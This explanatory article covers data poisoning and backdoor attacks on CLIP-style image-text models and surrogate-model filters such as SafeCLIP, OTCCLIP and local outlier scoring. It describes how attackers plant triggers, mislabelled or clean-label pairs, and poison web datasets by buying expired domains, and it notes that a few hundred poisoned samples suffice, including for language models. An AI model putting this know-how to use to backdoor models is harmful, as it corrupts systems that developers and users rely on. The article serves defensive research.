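# Filtering poisoned image-text datasets with a surrogate model

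## How image-text data is poisoned, and how a surrogate model filters it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants misleading examples where a developer is likely to collect them, and doesn't need access to the model. Models that learn from images and their captions are easy to attack this way because their datasets contain millions or billions of examples from the public web, and nobody checks them all.

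One defence is to filter the data with a surrogate model. The developer trains the surrogate on the untrusted dataset, then uses it to give each pair (an image and its text) a suspicion score. The developer deletes the pairs with the highest scores, discards the surrogate and trains a second model, the final model, on the remaining pairs. The surrogate has itself learned from the poison, which could make its scores less accurate or more accurate, depending on how image-text models learn.

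### How CLIP learns

The standard example is CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The image-caption similarity of a pair is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of its image and caption.

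Training goes batch by batch. A batch of N pairs allows N² matches between an image and a caption, of which only N are real. Training raises the similarity of the real matches and lowers that of the other N² − N. If s_ij stands for the similarity between image i and caption j, the quantity that training tries to make small, the contrastive loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

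The first logarithm contains caption i's share of the total score when image i is compared with all the captions in the batch. The second contains image i's share when caption i is compared with all the images. Lowering the temperature τ makes small differences in similarity count more.

Suppose a batch contains three pairs. A photo of a dog has the caption "a dog on a beach", and a photo of a cake has the caption "a birthday cake". The third pair is poisoned. An attacker has changed the caption of a deer picture to "An image of cat", as in an illustration from *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). Suppose also that CLIP, early in its training, gives the following similarities. The numbers are invented, with τ = 0.1 for easy arithmetic (Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07 and let training adjust it).

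| | Dog caption | Cake caption | Cat caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Cake photo | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Deer photo | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Dividing the dog photo's row by τ gives 3, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 20.1, 1 and 7.4, so the photo's own caption gets 20.1 out of 28.5, a share of 0.71, and the photo's loss term is −log 0.71, or 0.35. The cake photo's own caption gets a share of 0.91, for a term of 0.09. The deer photo is nearer to the dog caption than to the cat caption it came with, so its own caption gets a share of only 0.24, for a term of 1.41. The table is symmetric, so the columns yield the same three terms as the rows, and the batch loss is their mean, 0.62.

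About three quarters of that loss comes from the poisoned pair. If training raises the similarity of the deer photo and the cat caption from 0.10 to 0.30, their term drops from 1.41 to 0.35, a larger reduction than the two clean pairs could provide. The contrastive loss does not distinguish a wrong caption from a correct one that the model hasn't yet learned to match to its image, so training pulls image and caption together in both cases.

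The poisoning causes errors when someone uses the model to classify pictures. CLIP can sort pictures into classes it was never specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. If an attacker has moved a dog picture's embedding close enough to the "cat" caption, the picture is classified as a cat.

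### Three kinds of poison

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen image. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study such attacks on CLIP-like models. To have a particular photo of a shop front recognised as basketball, the attacker publishes that photo several times with different captions, such as "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball". The captions must vary because training could match a single caption to the image by moving the caption's embedding and leaving the image's in place. When the captions vary, it is easier to move the image's embedding. Developers delete exact duplicates, but Carlini and Terzis evaded this by adding a little random noise to the image or a few irrelevant words to the caption, without weakening the attack.

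A backdoor is more general. The attacker adds the same pattern, called the trigger, to many different images and gives them all captions that name the target. The deer captioned as a cat is a backdoor example if it has, for instance, a small checkerboard in one corner. After training on such examples, the model will classify any picture with the checkerboard as a cat and behave normally otherwise. Carlini and Terzis used a trigger of 16 by 16 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, about 0.5% of the area. *CleanCLIP* (2023) extended the attack from patches to triggers that blend a second picture faintly into the whole image or warp the image slightly. The trigger can also be text. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), Yao, Zhao and colleagues planted a word or a sentence in captions so that any later search query containing it retrieves pictures of the attacker's choice. They argue that a text trigger is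 more likely to survive, since websites crop and compress images but leave captions unchanged.

Anyone who looked at the deer pair would notice that the caption is false. A clean-label attack avoids this by adding the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target. For example, the attacker might put a small checkerboard in the corner of a photo of bananas on a table and keep its truthful caption about bananas. The checkerboard appears with the word "banana" often enough for the model to connect the two. Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports a rough search for the lowest poison rate, or share of poisoned pairs in the dataset, at which each attack still worked. The ordinary patch attack needed 0.01% and always succeeded. Its clean-label version needed 0.07%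 and succeeded on 95% of test images with one type of image encoder, but on only 19% with another.

### How few pairs are enough

Before 2021, clean-label attacks on ordinary image classifiers had to poison about 1% of the training data on average. At such rates, an attacker would have had to alter roughly a million of CLIP's images. Carlini and Terzis showed that far fewer were enough. They trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of 3 million captioned web images. Poisoning three pairs, or 0.0001% of the data, made the model misclassify the target image in 40% of trials. Poisoning 300 pairs, or 0.01%, produced a backdoor that worked half the time.

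The 0.01% poisoning rate is old but still used as a test setting, for example in the patch attack of Huang and colleagues. They measured a 100% success rate, compared with 50% for Carlini and Terzis. One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues used stock phrases as captions, like those in zero-shot classification, which makes the attack easier, while Carlini and Terzis took their captions from the dataset. Chen and colleagues, however, poison 0.5% of the data, fifty times as much, so their results are not directly comparable with those at 0.01%, even on the same dataset.

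The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, so collecting more data doesn't make a developer much safer. With 300 poisoned pairs, Carlini and Terzis got a backdoor about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. With only 75, the backdoor weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs, so dataset size does matter when there are very few poisoned pairs. Larger models were also easier to backdoor than smaller ones. Language models behave in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest.

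To carry out these attacks, an attacker must get the poisoned pairs into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this. Large image-text datasets are mostly lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and an attacker who buys one can choose what images later users download from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million pairs, for no more than $60 a year.

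The buyer of a domain can swap the image but not the caption, which is fixed in the list, so the buyer can look for captions that already name the target. In a local simulation, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the dataset, and changed the model's output for a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They also searched Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already done this, and found none. The attack is cheap and worked in simulation, but nobody has yet documented its use in practice. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted integrity checks, which compare a downloaded image with a fingerprint of the original. These checks catch later swaps but not pairs that were already poisoned when the dataset's maintainers first found them, so the developer needs a filter for those.

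### The filtering procedure

The defender holds the dataset and controls the training. Huang and colleagues assume that the defender does not know the poison rate, the trigger, the target or which pairs are poisoned. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender does not even know whether the dataset contains any poison. This assumption is more realistic, but it makes filtering harder, because a filter that always removes something will remove good data from a clean dataset.

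The attacker can add or alter a small number of pairs but cannot interfere with the training. Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Yao and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the model and can plant between 1 and 10,000 pairs, with no guarantee that they will end up in the dataset. In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) assume the attacker knows the model's structure, training algorithm and settings. Li and colleagues assume the attacker also knows about published defences and, in their hardest tests, the filter itself. A good result against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter is weaker evidence of its effectiveness than it seems.

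Filtering with a surrogate then takes five steps.

1. Train the surrogate on the whole untrusted dataset.
2. Use it to give every pair a suspicion score. This could be the image-caption similarity with its sign reversed, or a measure of how the pair's embedding lies among its neighbours.
3. Rank the pairs by score.
4. Remove all pairs beyond a cut-off, which may be a particular score or a fixed share of the dataset.
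5. Train the final model from scratch on the pairs that remain.

The ranking of the pairs matters more than their exact scores, since only the ranking determines which pairs are removed first. The final model has to be trained from scratch because the surrogate may already contain the backdoor. The two models can have different architectures, so a developer can use whichever surrogate ranks the pairs best. Most of the added compute goes to training the surrogate. Huang and colleagues put one training run on Conceptual Captions at about 100 GPU-hours, while computing their scores takes 15 minutes on four GPUs, so a surrogate the same size as the final model roughly doubles the total compute.

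### Measuring a filter

Suppose two filters rank a dataset of 1,000 pairs, 10 of them poisoned. Filter A puts nine of the poisoned pairs at ranks 1 to 9 and the tenth at rank 500. Filter B puts 40 clean pairs first, then all ten poisoned pairs at ranks 41 to 50.

Recall is the share of poisoned pairs that a filter removes, and the false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it removes. Deleting the 50 pairs that filter A scores highest removes 9 of the 10 poisoned pairs, a recall of 90%, and 41 of the 990 clean ones, a false positive rate of 4.1%. Both figures depend on the cut-off, but AUC does not because it measures the whole ranking. AUC is the probability that a random poisoned pair has a higher score than a random clean one. Filter A scores the poisoned pair higher in 9,410 of the 10 × 990 = 9,900 possible combinations of one poisoned and one clean pair, an AUC of 95.1%.

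| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Recall after removing 10 pairs | 90% | 0% |
| False positive rate after removing 10 pairs | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Recall after removing 50 pairs | 90% | 100% |
| False positive rate after removing 50 pairs | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| False positive rate needed for 100% recall | 49.5% | 4.0% |

The two filters have nearly the same AUC but perform very differently in use. If a defender removes exactly as many pairs as there are poisons, filter A removes nine of the ten poisoned pairs and filter B removes none. Removing every poisoned pair means also losing half of the clean data with filter A, but only 4% with filter B. This is why Chen and colleagues report the false positive rate at full recall alongside the AUC. Li and colleagues' filter sets its own cut-off, so they report its recall and false positive rate directly, which average 98.4%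 and 5.4% over 19 attack configurations. On the toy dataset, those rates would mean removing nearly all ten poisoned pairs and about 53 clean ones.

An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. An AUC far below 50% means that the ranking is backwards, with the poisoned pairs among the least suspicious. Reversing the scores would then make a good filter, but the defender would have to know that they need reversing. Recall, false positive rate and AUC can only be computed by someone who knows which pairs are poisoned. Researchers know because they planted the poisoned pairs themselves, but a developer with a dataset from the web doesn't, and so can't compute any of the three.

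The attack success rate is measured on the final model, not on the ranking. For a backdoor, the tester adds the trigger to a set of test images and counts how often the model gives the attacker's answer. If the model labels 6 out of 200 pictures with the checkerboard as "cat", the rate is 3%. Targeted poisoning involves only one image per attack, so the tester must repeat the attack on many images; Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models to do this. Recall cannot replace the attack success rate, which is the figure that matters in the end, because the one poisoned pair that filter A leaves behind at a cut-off of 50 may be harmless or may be enough for a targeted attack to succeed. Testers also check the final model's accuracy on ordinary images, because a developer could defeat any attack by deleting most of the data, which would make the model less accurate.

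These final models have modest accuracy. Even with the better of their two image encoders, the poisoned models trained by Huang and colleagues classify only about 17% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. Most research groups cannot afford to train a model at the scale of the original CLIP for every attack and every defence, so most of what is known about filtering comes from datasets of a few million pairs.

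### Which model should do the scoring

A defender can train the surrogate briefly, train it fully, or use a public model pretrained on other data. The choice changes what a score means. A briefly trained surrogate has learned roughly what deer and cats look like but has not yet learned the mismatched pair, the deer with the cat caption. It therefore gives that pair a low image-caption similarity, which is grounds for suspicion. But Yang and colleagues found that at a poison rate of 0.01%, poisoned pairs are inseparable from clean ones after a single ordinary epoch (one pass through the dataset), and they designed their method, SafeCLIP, to keep the two apart for longer.

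A fully trained surrogate learns to match the deer image with its cat caption, so their similarity is high. Deleting the pairs with low similarity would then keep the poison and discard clean pairs that happen to be difficult. The defender needs another signal, such as how far the poisoned embeddings lie from the others, which local outlier detection measures. A public pretrained model still gives the deer and its cat caption a low similarity because it has never trained on the pair, and the defender doesn't need to train a surrogate. But the defender then has to trust a model whose own training data probably came from the same web.

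## Scoring pairs with a briefly trained surrogate

A web dataset may contain thousands of pairs that connect pictures of deer with the word "deer", while an attacker adds only a few hundred that connect such pictures with "cat". A model should therefore learn the common association first, which is why a briefly trained surrogate gives a poisoned deer photo and its caption a low similarity.

The problem is that this stage is short. It ended after one ordinary epoch for Yang and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues' targeted text attacks succeeded half the time by the second epoch. Stopping much earlier doesn't obviously help, because a model that has barely begun to connect images with text gives every pair a more or less arbitrary similarity. Yang and colleagues' method, SafeCLIP, avoids this by doing most of the early training without pairing any image with its caption.

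### The warm-up

For the first five epochs, the image encoder trains only on images and the text encoder only on captions. The image encoder learns to give similar embeddings to an image and an altered copy of it, such as a cropped or recoloured version, and to keep different images apart. The text encoder learns the same way from captions and altered copies of them. The deer photo ends up near other deer photos, and "An image of cat" ends up near other captions about cats. Neither encoder can learn the false association, because neither trains on both the image and its caption.

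Poisoned images could still form a tight cluster of their own, since they all carry the same trigger or, in targeted poisoning, are copies of one picture. To prevent this, SafeCLIP keeps a pool of embeddings from recent batches and pulls the altered copy towards the original's nearest neighbour in the pool, instead of towards the original. If n_i is that neighbour for image i, and z_i⁺ is the embedding of the altered copy, the loss for image i in a batch of N is

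$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\langle n_i,\,z_i^{+}\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle n_i,\,z_k^{+}\rangle/\tau}}$$

where the angle brackets stand for similarity. The neighbour of a deer with a checkerboard in its corner will usually be some other deer, because so few images in the pool have the checkerboard. When Yang and colleagues left the neighbours out, targeted poisoning succeeded on 12.5% of target images in a sample of one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, and on 25% in two smaller datasets, MSCOCO and Visual Genome. With the neighbours it succeeded on none.

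After the five epochs, images of deer are close together and captions about deer are close together, but the two groups may be far apart. SafeCLIP therefore makes one pass through all the pairs with the ordinary contrastive loss, at a learning rate of 0.000005, a hundredth of the rate it uses later. Steps this small can bring a large group of images closer to a large group of captions, because thousands of pairs push the model in the same direction, but they have little effect on a single mismatched pair. A poisoned image of a deer should move with the other deer images towards the captions about deer, rather than towards its own caption.

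### From similarity to probability

Every pair now has an image-caption similarity, and SafeCLIP has to decide which similarities are high enough to trust. It fits a two-component Gaussian mixture, which treats the similarities as draws from two overlapping bell curves, one low and one high. A standard procedure, expectation-maximisation, finds the mean, spread and weight of each curve that best fit the data. The probability that a pair with similarity s belongs to the high curve is then

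$$p(s)=\frac{w_H\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_H,\sigma_H)}{w_L\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_L,\sigma_L)+w_H\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_H,\sigma_H)}$$

where w is a curve's weight, μ its mean, σ its standard deviation and 𝒩 its height at s. Pairs with a probability above 0.9 go into what SafeCLIP calls the safe set, and all the others go into the risky set.

As an invented example, suppose the low curve has a mean of 0.10 and a weight of 0.7, the high curve has a mean of 0.25 and a weight of 0.3, and both have a standard deviation of 0.05. A pair with a similarity of 0.20 is two standard deviations from the low mean and one from the high mean, so the ratio of the weighted heights, low to high, is 0.7 × e⁻² to 0.3 × e⁻⁰·⁵, or 0.095 to 0.182. The probability that the pair belongs to the high curve is therefore 0.182 / (0.095 + 0.182), or 0.66.

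| Similarity | Low curve | High curve | Probability of the high curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.041 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.182 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.008 | 0.300 | 0.97 |

With these curves, requiring a probability of 0.9 amounts to requiring a similarity of at least 0.226. Lowering the requirement to 0.5 moves the cut-off to 0.189 and lets in the pair at 0.20. Since the probability rises steadily with the similarity here, the mixture leaves the ranking as it was and only chooses where to cut. (If the two curves have different spreads, the order can reverse at the extremes.)

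At a poison rate of 0.05%, poisoned pairs are far too few to make up the low curve, which must consist almost entirely of clean pairs that the model has not yet learned to match. Fitting the mixture would produce two curves even in a dataset with no poison. The probability is therefore not the chance that a pair is clean, though it is easily mistaken for it.

### How long to train

Yang and colleagues varied the length of both parts of the warm-up and measured the percentage of poisoned pairs that ended up in the safe set. They used targeted poisoning at a rate of 0.05%. The last column shows the equivalent number of pairs for a dataset with 500 poisoned pairs.

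| Epochs on images and captions separately | Passes with the contrastive loss | Share of poisoned pairs in the safe set | Out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12.28% | 61 |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2 | 6.8% | 34 |

The first row is roughly what chance would produce. With the full warm-up, the safe set contains about 11% of the million-pair sample, and a random 11% of the data would contain about 11% of the poison. If the safe set was about the same size without the contrastive pass, the similarities carried no information about poisoning. One contrastive pass makes the ranking very good at the top, but a second pass, even at a hundredth of the normal learning rate, undoes much of the gain.

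SafeCLIP seems less sensitive to the learning rate. Raising it tenfold for the single pass left the attack success rate at 0% on three datasets. This is hard to reconcile with the damage from a second pass, unless the rest of SafeCLIP's training can prevent the attack despite a few dozen poisoned pairs in the safe set. The results are also not directly comparable, because the learning-rate experiment measured the final attack success rate and the second-pass experiment measured the contents of the safe set.

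An older method, Anti-Backdoor Learning, makes the opposite assumption about timing. Developed for ordinary image classifiers, it treats a low loss early in training as suspicious, on the assumption that a model learns a backdoor faster than real content. When Huang and colleagues applied it to CLIP, averaging each pair's loss over the first ten epochs, the AUC for the patch backdoor was 28%. Poisoned pairs tended to have higher losses than clean ones, which is consistent with SafeCLIP's reasoning. For a backdoor that blends a faint second picture into the image, the AUC was 60%, so poisoned pairs tended to have slightly lower losses. A defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know whether to treat low or high losses as suspicious.

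One advantage of a short warm-up is speed. Each of its six epochs takes about as long as an ordinary CLIP epoch, and fitting the mixture takes about a third as long, so the surrogate takes about 13% of the time of a 48-epoch training run.

### 500 poisoned pairs in a million

In the million-pair sample, a poison rate of 0.05% means 500 poisoned pairs and 999,500 clean ones. Yang and colleagues published the safe set's size and poison rate for four values of the required probability. Multiplying the size by the rate gives the number of poisoned pairs in the safe set.

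| Required probability | Share of data in the safe set | Pairs in the safe set | Poisoned pairs among them | Clean pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8% | 58,000 | 0 | 94% |
| 0.9 | 11.4% | 114,000 | 0.4 | 89% |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 290,000 | 9 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 452,000 | 28 | 55% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the safe set contains fewer than one poisoned pair on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes the set four times as large and its poison rate about 17 times as high, so it contains about 65 times as many poisoned pairs. Carlini and Terzis needed only three poisoned pairs to make a targeted attack work in 40% of trials.

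This would make a poor filter in the sense of the five steps. Deleting everything outside the safe set at 0.9 would remove 99.9% of the poison, but also 89% of the clean data. Even at 0.5, it would remove more than half of the clean data and miss 6% of the poison. The warm-up finds a small group of pairs that are almost certainly clean, which is easier than finding a small group that contains all the poison.

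SafeCLIP can tolerate this because it doesn't delete any pairs. The surrogate becomes the final model. It trains with the contrastive loss on randomly altered images and captions from the safe set, and continues to train on the images and captions of the risky set separately. After each epoch, SafeCLIP recomputes the similarities, ranks the pairs and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset. A poisoned pair that enters the safe set in one epoch can drop out in the next. When Yang and colleagues stopped training on the risky set, targeted poisoning succeeded on 12.5% of targets.

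After 64 epochs the safe set included 80% of the million pairs, and Yang and colleagues report that it gained no additional poison during the longer training. If so, the final ranking was much better than the one after the warm-up, because nearly all the poison was in the bottom fifth. A long-trained model can apparently still give poisoned pairs low similarities if it has almost never trained on them. A defender who wanted to filter first and retrain afterwards might do better to rank the data with this model than with the warm-up model, though this would require a full training run.

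### Attack success, and what others measured

When Yang and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on all of Conceptual Captions, it reduced the success rate of every attack to 0% or close to it. Accuracy on ImageNet was slightly lower than undefended CLIP's, at 18.2% against 19.4%, but average accuracy over ten test datasets was 0.9 percentage points higher. Huang and colleagues later trained SafeCLIP on the same dataset with the published settings and got much less protection. The table gives attack success rates without a defence and then with SafeCLIP.

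| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.75% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Patch backdoor | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 58.3% → 0% | 95.0% → 19.9% |
| Blended second picture | 100% → 0.3% | 75.9% → 53.6% |
| Warped image | 96% → 0% | 83.8% → 9.4% |

Huang and colleagues used lower poison rates in every row, so heavier poisoning can't explain the difference. Their backdoors did have the advantage of stock captions, while Yang and colleagues took theirs from the dataset. The row for targeted poisoning rests on few images in both studies. Huang and colleagues attacked a single picture, so their success rate could only be 0% or 100%. They poisoned 0.01% of their 2.3 million pairs, which means about 230 pairs targeted that picture. Yang and colleagues attacked 16 pictures, each with fewer than 100 pairs if they divided the poison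 evenly. Zero successes in 16 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate as high as 17%.

The two studies agree better on detection. For targeted poisoning, with the same type of image encoder as in the original study, Huang and colleagues found that catching 95% of the poisoned pairs with SafeCLIP's ranking after the warm-up meant removing 60% of the clean ones. The threshold table of Yang and colleagues implies almost the same result, with 94% of the poisoned pairs and 55% of the clean ones removed. The AUCs that Huang and colleagues found for the ranking ranged from 44% to 92%, depending on the attack and the image encoder, so their results can look like a failure to reproduce the original even though the comparable setup gave similar numbers.

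The ranking was also less reliable on some datasets than on others. On RedCaps, another collection of pairs from the web, Huang and colleagues used a photo filter as the trigger and measured an AUC of 6%. The surrogate scored the poisoned pairs as more similar than nearly all the clean ones, so a defender who deleted the least similar pairs would have kept almost all of the poison. Either six epochs, five of them without any pairs, were already too many for this trigger, or the filter made the images match their false captions better from the start. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

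Other attacks have succeeded more often against SafeCLIP than those in the original tests. Yao and colleagues trained on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions for only ten epochs. Under SafeCLIP, an older targeted attack still succeeded 25% of the time, and their own attack, which generates captions typical of the target class, succeeded 64% of the time. Clean-label pairs are in principle harder to filter by low similarity, because their captions match their images.

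Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weak against high poison rates. At 0.1%, targeted poisoning succeeded on one of the 16 pictures in the million-pair sample. At 0.5%, the warm-up no longer separated most of the poison from the clean data, although a patch backdoor at that rate still failed on the smaller MSCOCO. The separation probably failed because 5,000 poisoned pairs in a million are enough to form one of the large groups that the slow contrastive pass is meant to match up. More poison can therefore be harder to detect than less, though planting it would take an attacker more resources.

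Papers also disagree about SafeCLIP's effect on accuracy. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which presents a new backdoor attack, reports that SafeCLIP cut the attack's success rate to 0.37% but left an accuracy of about 15% to 20% on clean images, too low for practical use. Undefended models trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions do no better on ImageNet, so the size of the loss depends on the starting model. The loss would matter a great deal to a developer who could otherwise have had a much better model, but experiments on small academic datasets can't show how much SafeCLIP would reduce accuracy at the scale of the original CLIP.

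### Comparing patches and words

The methods so far use one embedding for the whole image and one for the whole caption. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, argue that this is too coarse. If the deer in the poisoned image stands on grass and the caption is "a cat on the grass", much of the caption is correct, so a single similarity score can be high even though "cat" is wrong. Their method, OTCCLIP, compares parts of the image with individual words.

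The image encoder produces an embedding for each patch of the picture before it combines them, and the text encoder produces one for each token (a word or part of a word). OTCCLIP sets the cost of matching patch u with token v at C_uv = 1 − S_uv, where S_uv is their similarity. It then looks for the cheapest way of matching all the patches with all the tokens, which is an optimal transport problem:

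$$d=\min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_v T_{uv}=k_u,\;\;\sum_u T_{uv}=q_v$$

T_uv is the amount of patch u that goes to token v. The constraints require the amounts leaving each patch u to add up to its share k_u, and the amounts reaching each token v to add up to its share q_v. In practice, OTCCLIP adds a smoothing term, which lets it approximate the solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of T (Sinkhorn iteration).

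Suppose a picture has only two patches, deer and grass, and its caption is reduced to "cat" and "grass", with each patch and each word given a share of one half. The deer patch has a similarity of 0.2 with "cat" and 0.1 with "grass", while the grass patch has 0.0 with "cat" and 0.8 with "grass". Matching deer with "cat" and grass with "grass" gives a total of 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.5. The opposite matching gives 0.95, so the distance is the smaller total, 0.5. If the caption said "deer" instead of "cat", with a similarity of 0.8 to the deer patch, the distance would be 0.2. The distance is larger with "cat" because the word has to be matched with some part of the picture, and the good match on the grass can't make up for the poor one.

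OTCCLIP uses this distance to replace captions rather than to delete pairs. In every second epoch, it gives each image the caption with the smallest distance from a pool of 10,000. A deer image with a false caption would then usually get a caption about deer. Two further loss terms, also based on optimal transport, align patches with words and preserve the relations among the patches and among the words. They limit the harm when the new caption fits badly.

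Zhang and colleagues tested five attacks on three datasets, and the attack success rate was 0% in 13 of the 15 combinations. The exceptions were 6.25% for targeted poisoning on MSCOCO and 0.3% for the blended picture on the million-pair sample. SafeCLIP did worse in the same tests. Its rates on MSCOCO were 25% for targeted poisoning and 37% for the blended picture, though none exceeded 6.25% on the million-pair sample. It's hard to say how demanding the tests were, because Zhang and colleagues give the poison rate as 0.05% in one sentence and as 0.5% to 5% in another. The higher rates would put SafeCLIP outside the range for which its designers recommend it.

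OTCCLIP was also more accurate, averaging 13.1% over ten zero-shot tests on the million-pair sample, against 11.7% for SafeCLIP and 10.4% for undefended CLIP. Its epochs took about two hours, and SafeCLIP's took over four, since SafeCLIP trains on altered copies of the large risky set. (By the measurements of Yang and colleagues, a SafeCLIP epoch takes no longer than an ordinary one.)

There is less evidence for the central claim, that local comparison catches poisoned pairs that whole-image similarity misses. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the transport distance with whole-image similarity and kept the rest of OTCCLIP, targeted poisoning rose from 0% to 12.5%, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 10.5% to 8.6%. With 16 target pictures, as in the SafeCLIP tests they followed, 12.5% is two pictures. They also don't report recall or AUC, so it is untested whether the transport distance would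 rank poisoned pairs well enough to serve as a suspicion score.

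## Scoring pairs with a fully trained surrogate

By the end of training, image-caption similarity no longer reveals which pairs are poisoned. Huang and colleagues trained a CLIP model for 30 epochs on Conceptual Captions with a patch backdoor, and it classified every test image containing the trigger as a banana, the attacker's target.

However, learning the trigger also changes where the poisoned images lie in the embedding space. Images of a deer, a street and a wedding that all have the same checkerboard in the corner end up close together, away from other images of deer, streets and weddings. Huang and colleagues therefore look for images whose embeddings have few neighbors, and ignore how well each image matches its caption.

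### Distance, density and dimension

They train CLIP on the whole untrusted dataset in the ordinary way, then draw random batches of 2,048 pairs (the training batches had 1,024). Within each batch, they measure the distance from each image's embedding to those of all the other images and all the captions. Comparing every image with the entire dataset of 2.3 million pairs would take about a thousand times as many distance calculations.

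The simplest suspicion score is the k-distance, which is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour. Huang and colleagues set k to 16. But some clean images also have a large k-distance, because their subject is unusual or varied. Clean images of old maps, for instance, might be thinly spread in the embedding space.

The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, allows for this by comparing an image's k-distance with those of its neighbours. If q is the image and NN_k(q) the set of its k nearest neighbours, then

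$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Suppose k is 3, an image has a k-distance of 0.60, and its three neighbours have k-distances of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40. The ratios are 2, 2.4 and 1.5. Their mean, the SLOF, is 1.97, so the image is about twice as isolated as its neighbours. Now suppose an image of an old map also has a k-distance of 0.60, but its neighbours have k-distances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65. Its SLOF is about 1, so it does not look suspicious, although k-distance alone would rank it equally with the first image.

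A ratio of distances can understate a difference in density. Doubling the radius of a circle gives it four times the area, but doubling the radius of a ball gives it eight times the volume. If points lie along three dimensions, an image whose neighbours are twice as far away is therefore in a region with an eighth of the density. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024) points out that earlier density-based methods take no account of how the number of dimensions varies within a dataset. Its own score, DAO, raises each ratio to the power of the local dimension around the neighbour:

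$$\text{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{d(o)}$$

If d(o) is 3 for all three neighbours in the example, the terms become 8, 13.8 and 3.4, and DAO is 8.4. If every d(o) is 1, DAO equals SLOF. Only the ranking matters, so the higher number doesn't in itself make the image more suspicious. DAO can improve on SLOF mainly when the dimension varies across the embedding space.

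The local dimension has to come from the data. It measures how fast the number of points grows with distance. If F(r) is the share of points within distance r, the local dimension is the value of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero, which is exactly d when F grows as r to the power d. Huang and colleagues estimate it from the distances to the k nearest neighbours:

$$d(o)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in \text{NN}_k(o)}\log\frac{\text{dist}(o,p)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{-1}$$

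For the neighbour with a k-distance of 0.30, suppose the three nearest points are at 0.15, 0.225 and 0.30. The logarithms of these distances divided by 0.30 are −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their mean is −0.33, so the estimate is about 3.

### Why rarity helps

At a poison rate of 0.01%, most batches contain no poisoned pair. If a batch of 1,024 contains one, the chance that the other 1,023 are clean is 0.9999^1023, or about 90%. In the batches of 2,048 that Huang and colleagues used for scoring, the chance is about 81%. The poisoned image's nearest neighbours are then all clean images, which are far from it. In the full dataset, there would be about 230 poisoned images with the same trigger, and they could be one another's 16 nearest neighbours. Besides saving time, scoring in batches may therefore improve the ranking.

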